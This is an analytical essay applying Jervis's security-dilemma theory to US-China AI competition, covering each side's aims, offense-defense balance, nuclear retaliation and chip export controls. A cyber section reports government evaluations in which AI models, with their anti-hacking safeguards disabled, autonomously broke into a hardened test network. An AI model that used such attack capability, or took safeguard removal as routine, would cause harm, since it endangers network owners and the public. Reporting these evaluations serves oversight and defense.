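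Critics who want a harder line toward China offer some evidence that Washington's aims are limited. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, complain that the Action Plan mentions China only twice and does not discuss China's political goals. They also object to the 2026 National Defense Strategy's claim that "a decent peace, on terms favorable to Americans", is possible and that China could accept it, which they consider naive because they think China wants to overturn the present world order. Under Jervis's tests, however, a willingness to live with the rival would be evidence that a state is a security seeker, as would the talks about AI that Trump and Xi have held in 2026.

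The words "on terms favorable to Americans" make the offer less reassuring, because an expansionist state might also offer peace on terms favorable to itself. Whether Washington's aims are compatible with China's safety depends on how favorable the terms would have to be. Its aims are compatible if it would settle for military balance and a modest lead in AI, but may not be if it insists on unchallenged dominance, even if Americans sincerely want peace.

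American speeches suggest a bid for dominance more strongly than American chip policy does. A state determined to secure a decisive lead could have refused to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, but Washington loosened its controls. Jervis thought that analysts too often ignored opportunities that a state passed up. The decision to allow the sales is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, though, because Nvidia profits from them and some officials think that selling chips keeps China dependent on American technology.

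The largest American effort in AI is private. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, which also cites a projection that total American spending on AI computing will pass $2.8 trillion by 2029. That $650 billion is more than four times the target that Beijing's 2017 plan set for the size of China's whole AI industry in 2030. Spending and industry size are different measures, but the comparison gives some idea of how the American build-out might look from Beijing.

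Data center spending is weak evidence of what Washington wants, because companies expecting large profits would build the same data centers under either kind of government. Some executives do connect their business to the rivalry. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Such statements are better evidence of the policies companies want than of Washington's aims toward China.

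Each government's statements also suit its position. China is behind in chips and would benefit if everyone slowed down, so Dodge and Hochberg see its support for international limits as a trick. They expect Beijing to cheat, as Germany did after the First World War, but they assume that China resembles interwar Germany when they need to show it. They are right, though, that a state with expansionist aims would favor limits while it was behind. Chinese support for limits would be much better evidence of peaceful aims if it continued after China caught up.

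The United States is ahead, so it has less reason to regret the race. If it offered to freeze AI development at present levels, it would be acting much as it did in the Cold War, when it was willing to keep a status quo that favored it. A promise to keep winning better fits a state that is dissatisfied with its present position.

Both governments meet one of Jervis's tests, because each expects the worst of the other. *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and state media discussed DeepSeek after its success in January 2025. American officials treated the company's Nvidia chips as evidence that chips were getting past export controls. China's Xinhua news agency treated them as evidence that a blockade had failed, and accused Washington of trying to strangle Chinese industry. Mutual suspicion is necessary for a security dilemma, but it does not prove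 that one exists.

### What each side wants from military AI

China and the United States are both developing AI for unmanned weapons, faster analysis of intelligence and systems that help commanders choose targets. Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into weapons, intelligence and command. He wants China's armed forces to complete their basic modernization by 2035 and become world-class by mid-century. The Pentagon wants to adopt AI faster to preserve its military advantages.

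In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi Haotian, who teaches international relations at Peking University, argues that the rivalry is worse than a security dilemma because both sides want to use AI to change the status quo in their own favor, not only to preserve it. Chinese writers more often blame Washington alone. Qi also fears that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". This is the kind of regret one would look for when applying Jervis's tests, though Qi does not speak for the Chinese government.

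Qi's evidence does not fully support his conclusion. A state may want a military advantage because it does not trust a balance to keep it safe. After the mid-1960s, most American civilians who wanted nuclear superiority wanted it as insurance, as a stronger deterrent and to satisfy critics at home. Soviet forces in Europe were larger than Moscow needed to control its allies, and Soviet war plans called for an offensive. Jervis nevertheless found no reason to think that Soviet leaders seriously considered an unprovoked all-out attack after 1950, though Western governments looking at those forces had to assume that Moscow might be considering one.

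Rules for human control of weapons also don't show whether a state is expansionist or only wants security. The Pentagon requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. China says that military AI should remain under human control, and in November 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Both governments want to avoid an accidental war, but an expansionist state would want that too, because it would have to survive to benefit from its gains.

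Military choices that require a sacrifice would be better evidence of what each state wants. If Beijing accepted limits on a useful weapon while it was ahead, or Washington gave up an advantage it could have kept, that state would be more likely to be seeking security. If either spent heavily on AI forces that were useful for seizing territory but added little to its own protection, it would be more likely to be seeking expansion. General statements about intelligentization or battlefield advantage do not show which kind of force a country is building.

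### Taiwan and aims outside AI

The clearest evidence that China wants to change the status quo concerns Taiwan. Beijing's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, in EUCLERA's English translation, has a chapter on cross-strait relations and "National Reunification". The chapter's title also refers to peaceful development. Dodge and Hochberg, however, cite China's planning for an invasion of the island as a sign of its wider ambitions.

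Whether this makes China an expansionist state depends on how much it would risk. Jervis notes that almost every state would improve its position if it could do so safely and with little sacrifice. An aggressive state is willing to make large sacrifices and accept danger to do so. Plans for an invasion show that Beijing wants the option. It could have held off attacking so far because it is patient, satisfied with slow progress or afraid of losing, and these motives would lead to different behavior if the military balance changed.

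When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, Western leaders concluded that Stalin would run high risks to expand communist rule. Later evidence indicated that he was more cautious than that, and had approved the attack only because he was convinced that the United States would not resist. If Chinese leaders have a similar attitude toward Taiwan, a large military lead in AI could make an attack look safe to them, even if they had first sought the lead for protection.

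American officials can therefore worry about Chinese military AI without assuming that Beijing is building it to conquer anyone. China could also want Taiwan and still seek only security in AI, so a judgment about that dispute does not settle the purpose of every Chinese AI program.

Chinese officials could make the same mistake about the United States. Its alliances, support for Taiwan and criticism of Party rule may convince them that American AI policy is part of an effort to weaken China. Some Americans do want to weaken China, but a government could oppose an invasion of Taiwan and dislike the Communist Party while accepting a strong Chinese AI industry. To show that Washington wanted more than security, Chinese officials would need evidence that it would reject parity in AI even if parity left the United States and its allies safe.

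## Whether AI favors attack, and whether defense looks different

Two governments that want only safety will still threaten each other if the best way to stay safe is to be ready to attack. The severity of this problem depends on two conditions that Jervis identified in 1978. One is the offense–defense balance, or how easy attack is compared with defense. The other is distinguishability, or how well an observer can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. If AI makes attack easy and observers can't tell its offensive uses from its defensive ones, American and Chinese officials have good reason to fear each other even if neither side wants to expand. If AI strengthens defense, both countries can protect themselves with less risk of a spiral, and an expansionist state has less to gain.

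### Jervis's four worlds

The offense–defense balance determines how much a state must spend in an arms race to offset each dollar of its rival's forces, and whether striking first in a crisis is better than waiting.

Suppose China adds $8 billion of new forces, and each side can offset a dollar of the other's spending with 50 cents. The United States spends $4 billion, China answers with $2 billion, and the responses keep shrinking until the two have spent about $16 billion between them. If offsetting each dollar takes $1.50 instead, the United States spends $12 billion, China answers with $18 billion, and the race has no natural end, even if neither government is any more ambitious than before.

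Europe in 1914 shows how the balance between attack and defense affects a crisis. Generals believed that whichever army moved first could drive deep enough to disrupt the other's mobilization, so each side had a reason to attack first. Admirals knew that submarines, mines and coastal forts made it hopeless to attack a fleet in port. When war came, the armies rushed to attack while the navies prepared to defend themselves.

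If defensive forces look different from offensive ones, states that accept the status quo can recognize each other. An aggressor gives warning when it starts to build the weapons it needs for an attack, and governments that want an arms agreement know what to ban. Jervis combined the two variables into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
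| **Attack and defense look alike** | Severe security dilemma. Security seekers arm like aggressors and have reason to strike first. | Milder security dilemma. Each side's arms worry the other, but both can be safe at once. |
| **Attack and defense look different** | Little or no security dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Security seekers can choose weapons that do not threaten others. | Little or no security dilemma. Aggression is difficult and gives warning. |

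Jervis thought most of history came closest to the upper right of the table, and Europe before the First World War to the upper left. But by 1914, trenches and machine guns had given defense an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if Europe's leaders had understood this, they would have been in the safest of the four worlds. Officials' beliefs about a technology can therefore matter as much as its capabilities.

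Some theorists doubt that a bigger advantage for attack is always worse. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defense is strong and worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because keeping the peace then requires heavy arming and any war is large. A very strong attack advantage makes war likely, but also quicker and smaller. The smaller war is less reassuring if a quick defeat could be permanent, as people who expect a decisive strategic advantage from AI believe.

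### Cyberattacks

Hacking offers the best evidence so far on whether AI favors attack. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model how increased investment by both attackers and defenders helps the attacker when both sides are investing little, but helps the defender once both are investing a lot. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

Doubling the size of a defense can make it far more than twice as useful. A wall that covers half of a border does little good because an attacker can go around it, but a wall twice as long covers the whole border. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian frontier, partly because of the expense, and Germany's invasion plan exploited the gap.

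Software works in a similar way. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance, *p*, of finding any one of them. The attacker can use only the flaws it finds and the defender misses, which on average is 100*p*(1 − *p*). If each side finds 10 percent of the flaws, the attacker has about 9 to use. That number rises to about 25 at 50 percent, then falls to 9 at 90 percent and 1 at 99 percent. Better AI on both sides therefore helps the attacker until each finds half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

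But one flaw may be enough for a break-in. Even if both sides search independently and each finds 99 percent of the flaws, the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. That chance falls to about 10 percent only when both find 99.9 percent. The example also assumes that the program never changes. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that real systems change constantly and that even repairs can introduce new flaws.

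Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how fast AI is improving at cyberattacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest test network, Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

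Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the test network Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier test networks.

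Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three limits of the test: the testers had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The first matters little for rivalry between states, since a government could use a model without safeguards. The second matters more, because a security team might have noticed an intruder sometime in 15 hours and shut it out. The results show that AI can now cheaply defeat a good defense that does not react, but not how it would do against defenders using AI of the same quality.

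Defenders have begun to use such AI. In a two-week exercise, the AI Security Institute used several advanced models to look for mistakes in the setup of its own cloud systems, and found one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Google used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty version was released. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in November that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. He credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever (Martin, 2026).

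Attackers were slower than defenders to show results from AI. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, and experts had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November, the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attacks exploited no new weaknesses. So far, AI seems to have helped attackers mostly by letting them attack neglected systems faster and more cheaply.

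Many systems are neglected. Murphy and Stone cite a British government finding that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Companies that were slow to update used to be protected because attackers had too few skilled people to bother with them. AI removes that protection, and a company that does not install updates does not benefit when AI finds and fixes flaws.

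Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks that even well-run organizations cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarizes his reasons. Attackers get a clear signal when an attack works, and automated tools handle that kind of signal well. Defenders often cannot tell whether they have succeeded, and they work on live systems, where a bad repair can cause the outage they were trying to prevent. So a person has to weigh each step. If Chismon is right, attackers will gain more than defenders from equally good tools. In the example with 100 flaws, if defenders found and fixed half and attackers found 90 percent, attackers would have 45 left to use.

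An advantage in hacking could make a crisis more dangerous, even though it does not let one country conquer another. A secret flaw in a rival's power grid or military network is useful only until the rival fixes it. When software makers are fixing flaws at record rates, a military that has been saving such a flaw for a war has a reason to use it early. Crises may also start by mistake. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model taking over an attack where a different model had left off, which makes it harder to tell who was responsible. If Chinese spies broke into a network and criminals later used that access to do damage, American officials could blame Beijing for the damage.

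Hacking can also protect a weaker state. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite an argument by the political scientist Erik Gartzke that easy attacks in cyberspace can help defenders elsewhere. Taiwan, for example, might disrupt an invasion fleet's supplies by breaking into the networks that manage them.

Hacking between the United States and China currently belongs in or near the worst of Jervis's worlds, because attackers have the advantage against most civilian targets and a search for flaws looks the same whether the searcher means to fix them or use them. The best-defended military and company networks may be closer to the world where defense has the advantage, though the Zero Energy results make that less certain than it seemed a year ago.

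### Nuclear forces

Nuclear weapons put the superpowers in a safer position than hacking does, because each could retaliate after any attack. Jervis treats this ability as equivalent to strong defense. Both sides can have it at once, at modest expense. In 1978 the United States was spending less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack.

Anything that would let a state escape retaliation threatens this arrangement, even if it sounds defensive. A shield that could stop every missile would free its owner to attack, and so would a reliable way to find the other side's hidden weapons. Missile submarines and road-mobile launchers survive mainly because an enemy does not know where they are. AI might find them by combining sonar, satellite images and other data too extensive for people to search.

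Jervis considered a similar case, missile submarines, long before modern AI. If both sides rely on them and neither can find the other's, they are in the safest of his four worlds. If tracking improves enough, attack gains the advantage. A peaceful state could show its good intentions by not tracking the other's submarines, but Jervis doubted that it would, because a government that knows it is peaceful rarely sees why its tracking program should frighten anyone.

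James Fearon argues that AI will not end the ability to retaliate. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, covers systems up to and including superintelligence. A disarming strike would be extremely complex, and the attacker could never test the whole plan under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. It could also deliver a bomb in other ways, such as smuggling one into a city beforehand. Fearon thinks even a state without AGI would have many such options.

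The arithmetic of a first strike supports Fearon. If a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each, about five will survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 100 is only 0.6 percent. The attacker would need a 99.3 percent success rate per launcher to have an even chance of destroying them all. A leader who ordered the strike would be risking whole cities on that estimate.

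This calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. A break-in to a command network, or a new way to detect submarines, could expose many weapons at once. Keeping several kinds of forces makes it less likely that one weakness affects them all. Having more launchers also helps, since a country with only 20 would lose all of them in about 36 percent of attacks at the same 95 percent success rate. China's nuclear arsenal is smaller than the American one, so its leaders have more reason to worry about better tracking.

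Fearon accepts that AGI might weaken a country's ability to retaliate under present arrangements, and that the arms race to restore it could be dangerous and expensive. Countermeasures also take time, so a country that learned late of a rival's breakthrough might be exposed until it adapted. The countermeasures could also look threatening. Jervis noted that a state might want a very large number of land-based missiles either as insurance against a first strike or to carry one out.

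American efforts to protect ships near Taiwan might cause this kind of alarm. A system that used AI to track Chinese attack submarines could also detect the submarines that carry China's nuclear missiles. Washington would regard the system as protection for its fleet, but Beijing could not rule out that it was meant for a disarming strike. Jervis saw the same problem in American plans to hunt Soviet submarines in a long war in Europe. He suggested that the United States might do better to give up some of that ability in order to reassure Moscow.

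If Fearon is right, defense will keep the advantage in nuclear forces as long as both countries maintain their countermeasures. But tracking systems and larger missile forces serve more than one purpose, so the security dilemma would be milder but would still exist.

### A sudden lead

Believing that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage has much the same effect as believing that attack is overwhelmingly easy. Either belief leads a state to conclude that it is unsafe to be second or to wait, and that matching its rival may not be enough.

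How much a lead seems to matter depends on how fast people expect AI to improve. If capability doubles every year, a developer three months ahead is about 19 percent more capable than its rival. If it doubles every month, a three-month lead makes the developer eight times as capable. Officials who expect the slower rate can accept being behind for a while and try to catch up, while those who expect the faster rate may think the contest will be over before they can respond.

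According to Jervis, states that expect wars to be short and decisive arm heavily in peacetime, because a war will end before their factories can contribute. They react to ambiguous signs because clear evidence may come too late, and they seek allies in advance. Governments that believe an AI lead could be decisive have similar reasons to build computing clusters early, treat rumors of a secret Chinese or American project as fact, and secure the cooperation of countries that make chips. They may also consider sabotaging the rival's project.

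The belief that attack has the advantage can lead to war even if it is false. Europe's generals overestimated the power of attack in 1914, and their error helped to bring on the war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, similarly argues that even if AI cannot make a disarming first strike technically possible, a government that fears its rival is close to managing one might attack to prevent it. So Fearon's argument can help keep the peace only if leaders in Washington and Beijing believe it.

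Many European generals believed before World War I that attack had the advantage, and the fighting soon showed they were wrong. A mistaken belief that superintelligence would let one country dominate another could last much longer, because nobody can test it until someone builds superintelligence. Each new advance in AI might strengthen the belief, even if the advance had no bearing on whether it was true.

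Fearon also questions whether people who expect unlimited power from AI should want to race for it. If AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, he argues, no defense against it would be possible, and it would be rational to stop all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Like Katzke and Futerman, he doubts that Americans could safely trust even their own government with such power. The case for racing therefore assumes AI strong enough to overpower China but not so strong that Americans could no longer control whoever held it. Advocates could reply that such a level may exist and that laws could restrain the people in charge, but they would be relying on a fairly exact prediction about a technology that does not exist yet.

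If the belief that a lead in AI would be decisive is false, secure nuclear forces would be the most convincing way to correct it, because they would limit what even a very large lead could achieve.

### Telling defense from attack

States have long tried to judge one another's intentions from what they build. Jervis notes that a new railway alarms a neighbor more if it has no commercial value, because then it can only be for military use. Britain reasoned similarly in 1906 when it dismissed a Russian protest about British activity in part of Persia, saying the area mattered to Russia only if Russia wanted to attack or threaten India. States can rarely draw this kind of inference from data centers, because almost any large one has a plausible commercial use.

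AI models, like the data centers that house them, are ambiguous because the same model can be used for civilian work or for attack. GPT-6 Astra was the most capable model OpenAI had broadly deployed when it was released, and the first to reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the AI Security Institute's view that such abilities increasingly come as a by-product of general progress in programming and working independently. If so, a country cannot build the best programming assistant without also building a powerful tool for attack.

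Safeguards do not help a rival government distinguish defense from attack. They may stop members of the public from using a model to break into networks, but the rival has to consider what the model could do without them, as the British testers did. China and the United States would each have good reason to judge the other's models by their performance with the safeguards off.

Governments also find it hard to measure a rival's AI capability. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who also contributed to the RAND collection, thinks companies and countries can make informed estimates of one another's total computing power, because advanced chips come from a few very expensive factories. But a company can operate chips in another country, and better algorithms can get more out of the same hardware. He doubts anyone could tell from outward signs alone whether a given set of chips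 is doing civilian or military work.

The British test shows that a count of chips might reveal little about what a company's models can do. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra broke in on every run it finished. A foreign analyst who knew exactly how many chips OpenAI had would not have known that its models could now do this. Even the institute misjudged the pace, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

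Close ties between companies and armed forces make estimates of military AI even less certain. China's armed forces draw on civilian technology such as DeepSeek's models under a policy of "military-civil fusion", and the Pentagon buys AI from leading American developers. Suppose China has a million advanced chips and its armed forces use 20,000 of them. An American analyst could put China's military total at 20,000 by counting only the chips in military hands, or at a million by counting every chip that Beijing could take over in a war.

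Jervis observed that states usually calculate conservatively, so planners will tend to use the larger figure. Chinese planners who did this would be more alarmed than American ones, because American companies have far more computing power. Each side would then prepare for a military program that the other might never start.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection, say that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, an inspector would need access to both military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies deliberately make military systems recognizable, for example by using separate hardware. Distinguishability therefore depends partly on policy, although governments would have to give up some of the benefits of buying ordinary commercial technology.

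Some measures are already easier to recognize as defensive. At a disarmament conference between the world wars, the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, argued that some weapons could be classified even though no exact line separated offensive from defensive ones. In AI, installing security updates, protecting a power grid and isolating nuclear command systems from outside networks are clearly defensive. Reporting a flaw to the software maker is better still, because the reporting country gives up the chance to exploit it. The Linux repairs protect Chinese servers as well as American ones.

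Even measures that are clearly defensive do not prove peaceful intentions. Jervis points out that both police officers and criminals can use bulletproof vests. In 1936 the German foreign minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not come to their aid. China might likewise be more willing to move against Taiwan if it were safe from American hacking. Washington could reasonably welcome Chinese network defenses as less threatening than new weapons while still watching what Beijing did under their protection.

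### Whether anyone can measure the balance

Some critics think it is a mistake to ask whether AI favors attack. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* argues that technologies have no built-in balance and that their effects depend mostly on strategy and politics. In *What is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), the political scientist Rebecca Slayton similarly argued that nobody can assess the balance for cyberspace as a whole, because it depends on the skills of particular organizations and on what each side wants to achieve. She estimated that Stuxnet, the computer attack on Iran's nuclear program, very likely cost the attackers far more than it cost the defenders.

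Much of military history supports the critics. German tanks led the breakthrough into France in 1940, but a well-placed French tank force could have cut it off. After the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, analysts first thought that cheap new missiles had restored the advantage of defense over tanks and aircraft. Further study cast doubt on this, and Jervis found that no firm judgment was possible, even with evidence from the war. Experts are therefore unlikely to be able to determine before a war whether AI as a whole favors attack or defense.

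Garfinkel and Dafoe accept much of this criticism and prefer to speak of "an" offense–defense balance, specific to an objective, a kind of conflict and a set of opponents. They define it as the defender's investment divided by the least the attacker must invest to reach a chosen level of success. If a bank spends $1 million on security and a thief needs $3 million to have an even chance of breaking in, the balance is one third. If AI cuts the thief's cost to $500,000, the balance rises to two, which favors the attacker. The figure may change again if the bank doubles its spending, or if the thief only wants to shut down its website.

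Garfinkel and Dafoe think defense against drone swarms may follow the same pattern as software, with greater numbers helping the attacker at first and the defender later. They think missile defense probably doesn't follow it. AI that made both drones and interceptors cheaper could therefore eventually help Taiwan stop a drone attack without helping the United States or China stop a nuclear missile attack.

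The objection rules out a single verdict on AI, so it weakens any argument that the United States and China must be in a severe security dilemma because AI favors attack. Analysts can still gather evidence on narrower questions, though much of it will be secret. How much would China have to spend to shut down an American port's computers for a week, and how much would it cost to prevent that? Could the United States find every Chinese missile submarine on the same day? Would either country lose an important weapon by waiting another week in a crisis?

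Officials act on their beliefs about the balance between attack and defense, whether or not anyone can measure it. Before 1914, the belief that attack had the advantage influenced military budgets, alliances and war plans. A government that thought defense had the advantage in AI would spend on repairing software and protecting its nuclear forces, and could stay calm when its rival built another data center, while one that thought attack had the advantage would rush to match each new data center and treat every delay as a danger.

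## How each side has reacted to the other's AI moves

If fear of a rival's AI drives policy, it should show in how Washington and Beijing have responded to each other's moves. The spiral model predicts that pressure will bring counter-pressure and wider aims, while the deterrence model predicts that pressure will bring restraint and easing will bring new demands. Both governments have made many moves since October 2022, when the United States cut off most sales of advanced AI chips to China, but how the sequence reads depends on which move is treated as the first.

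### Before the chip controls

Chinese military writers worried about American AI years before the controls. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examines 140 Chinese articles on military AI from 1988 to 2022. Very few appeared before 2015, but interest then grew quickly for two main reasons. In late 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which Chinese strategists saw as a plan to use AI to stay ahead of China and Russia. Then in 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat a champion at the board game Go. Hu Xiaofeng, of China's National Defence University, warned that an army that fell behind in AI might never recover, "because war may not give you time to catch up".

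The White House published two reports on AI in 2016, which many Chinese strategists took as a sign that AI had become an American national strategy. China's own plan, which alarmed Washington, followed in July 2017. It had much in common with the American reports, so it was partly a response to them. The US military's Third Offset strategy was a response to growing Chinese and Russian military power, so each government can describe its own moves as a response to the other's.

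Most of the articles urged China to catch up with the United States, not overtake it. That is consistent with China being a security seeker, but also with other aims, since a country that is behind has to catch up first. The writers were mostly officers, defense engineers and academics, who do not speak for the Chinese military and tend to favor the technology they study.

China's drive to make its own chips also began before the American controls, but the controls may have made it larger. The state's main chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The five-year interval between rounds did not change after 2022, but the 2024 round was 69 percent larger than the one before it, compared with a 47 percent increase in 2019. Some of that growth would probably have come anyway, since advanced chip factories keep getting more expensive. The figures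 modestly support the idea that American pressure strengthened an existing Chinese program.

### Chips and minerals

The Commerce Department announced the controls on October 7, 2022. It said that China's military used supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said Washington was "not seeking a decoupling from China". Three weeks before the announcement, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. These statements gave Beijing grounds to see the controls either as a military precaution or as an attempt to hold China back.

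Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, explains how US export controls came to cover all of China. Since the 1990s Washington had approved exports for civilian use and refused those that would directly help China's military, which required American officials to tell the two apart. This became harder as Xi Jinping tied private companies more closely to the state and civilian industry more closely to the armed forces, so officials moved from restricting particular users to restricting the whole country. If Kot is right, Chinese policy helped bring on the controls without any new threat, by making civilian and military uses harder to distinguish. A spiral can start this way, although an expansionist China would have caused the same difficulty. Kot also cautions that the argument rests on a single case.

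China was slow at first to retaliate against the American chip export controls of October 2022. It filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization 66 days later. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips. On July 3, 2023, almost nine months after the controls, it announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, would require licenses. It cited national security, as Washington had. Three days earlier, the Netherlands, under American pressure, had announced its own limits on exports of chipmaking machines.

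The United States tightened its chip export rules again in October 2023. The stated aims, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, were to close loopholes and limit China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage. On December 2, 2024, the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and blacklisted 140 more companies. China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the next day.

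Beijing must have had the ban ready, because no government designs one like that overnight. A frightened government would have prepared to retaliate after 2022, but an ambitious one would also want such a ban available, so the speed of the reply does not show which kind China is.

The sharpest exchange began on September 30, 2025, when the Commerce Department published a rule extending its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Nine days later China announced its broadest controls yet on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. The controls covered some foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material. China would also review, case by case, rare earth sales for use in advanced chips and in AI with potential military uses. President Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff the following day.

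Both sides backed down after Trump and Xi met in South Korea on October 30, 2025. The United States suspended its ownership rule from November 10, 2025, to November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025), and China suspended its October controls for about as long.

In a pure spiral, the two governments would have kept escalating. Each government's threat seems to have persuaded the other to stop, but each also received a concession, so nobody can say whether the threats or the concessions mattered more. In Van Evera's terms, the episode looks most like the case in which threats and concessions both work.

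### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Some of the strongest reactions followed commercial products, not government policies. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, 54 days after the chip controls. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that its success caused anxiety in China about losing ground to the United States, and about ideology and the security of the regime, since a chatbot can discuss politics with millions of people. Beijing responded by regulating generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) while pushing Chinese companies to advance. In April 2023, regulators published draft rules that required generated content to reflect "core socialist values".

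Zeng calls this a security dilemma, but it is an unusual one because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and Washington had not built it to threaten anyone. American officials could hardly have reassured Beijing by promising not to use the chatbot for an attack, because Chinese officials were partly worried about what Chinese citizens might read. Fear of an American product led to the content rules, but they were aimed mainly at this domestic problem and did nothing to the United States.

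In Zeng's account, China's reaction and the technical success of DeepSeek then made the United States feel insecure, and the race intensified. The order of events is right, but the link between Chinese policy and DeepSeek is weak, since a Chinese hedge fund financed the company. Chinese businesses also saw from ChatGPT what was possible, and they would have tried to match it without instruction from Beijing. ChatGPT came out so soon after the chip controls that it is hard to say how much of China's AI effort in 2023 was a response to either.

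DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Within days Chuck Schumer, the leading Senate Democrat, told colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957. Trump described it as a "wake-up call". Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on January 27 because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer of its chips.

DeepSeek had trained the model on H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to meet the American limits. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing its chips to get around export controls, and asked whether other restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Liu and Widder describe a circle in which controls lead to weaker chips, a Chinese company does well with them, and its success becomes an argument for more controls. In April 2025, less than three months after R1, Washington halted sales of the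 H20, another chip that Nvidia had designed to meet the limits.

DeepSeek cannot explain all of the tightening that year, because the outgoing Biden administration published its AI Diffusion framework a week before R1 appeared. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes new controls on advanced chips and on the weights, or trained parameters, of some of the most capable closed models.

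When DeepSeek's success showed that China had nearly caught up in AI, many American officials concluded that the United States had to move faster. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue for the opposite response in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish may want to race an opponent who is ten miles away, but two runners who start side by side should agree to cancel the race. By this reasoning, China's progress made a truce more attractive to Washington.

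Their choice fits the spiral model if DeepSeek's success frightened them into seeing a hostile plan. It would also make sense if they had good reason to think China would exploit a lead. Their reaction shows that they were alarmed, but not whether the alarm was justified.

### Easing and tightening in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration withdrew the Biden framework in May 2025, saying the rule had "stifled American innovation". Its decision in July to allow H20 sales again was closer to a concession to Beijing. The reversal came three months after the halt, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to a deal under which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. China had restricted those exports in April after new American tariffs, so Chinese pressure apparently led to American restraint.

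China's next steps are the best evidence for the deterrence model. In August the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted looser limits on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. Two months later Beijing used rare earths as leverage again, on a much larger scale. An expansionist state that had learned pressure worked would behave this way.

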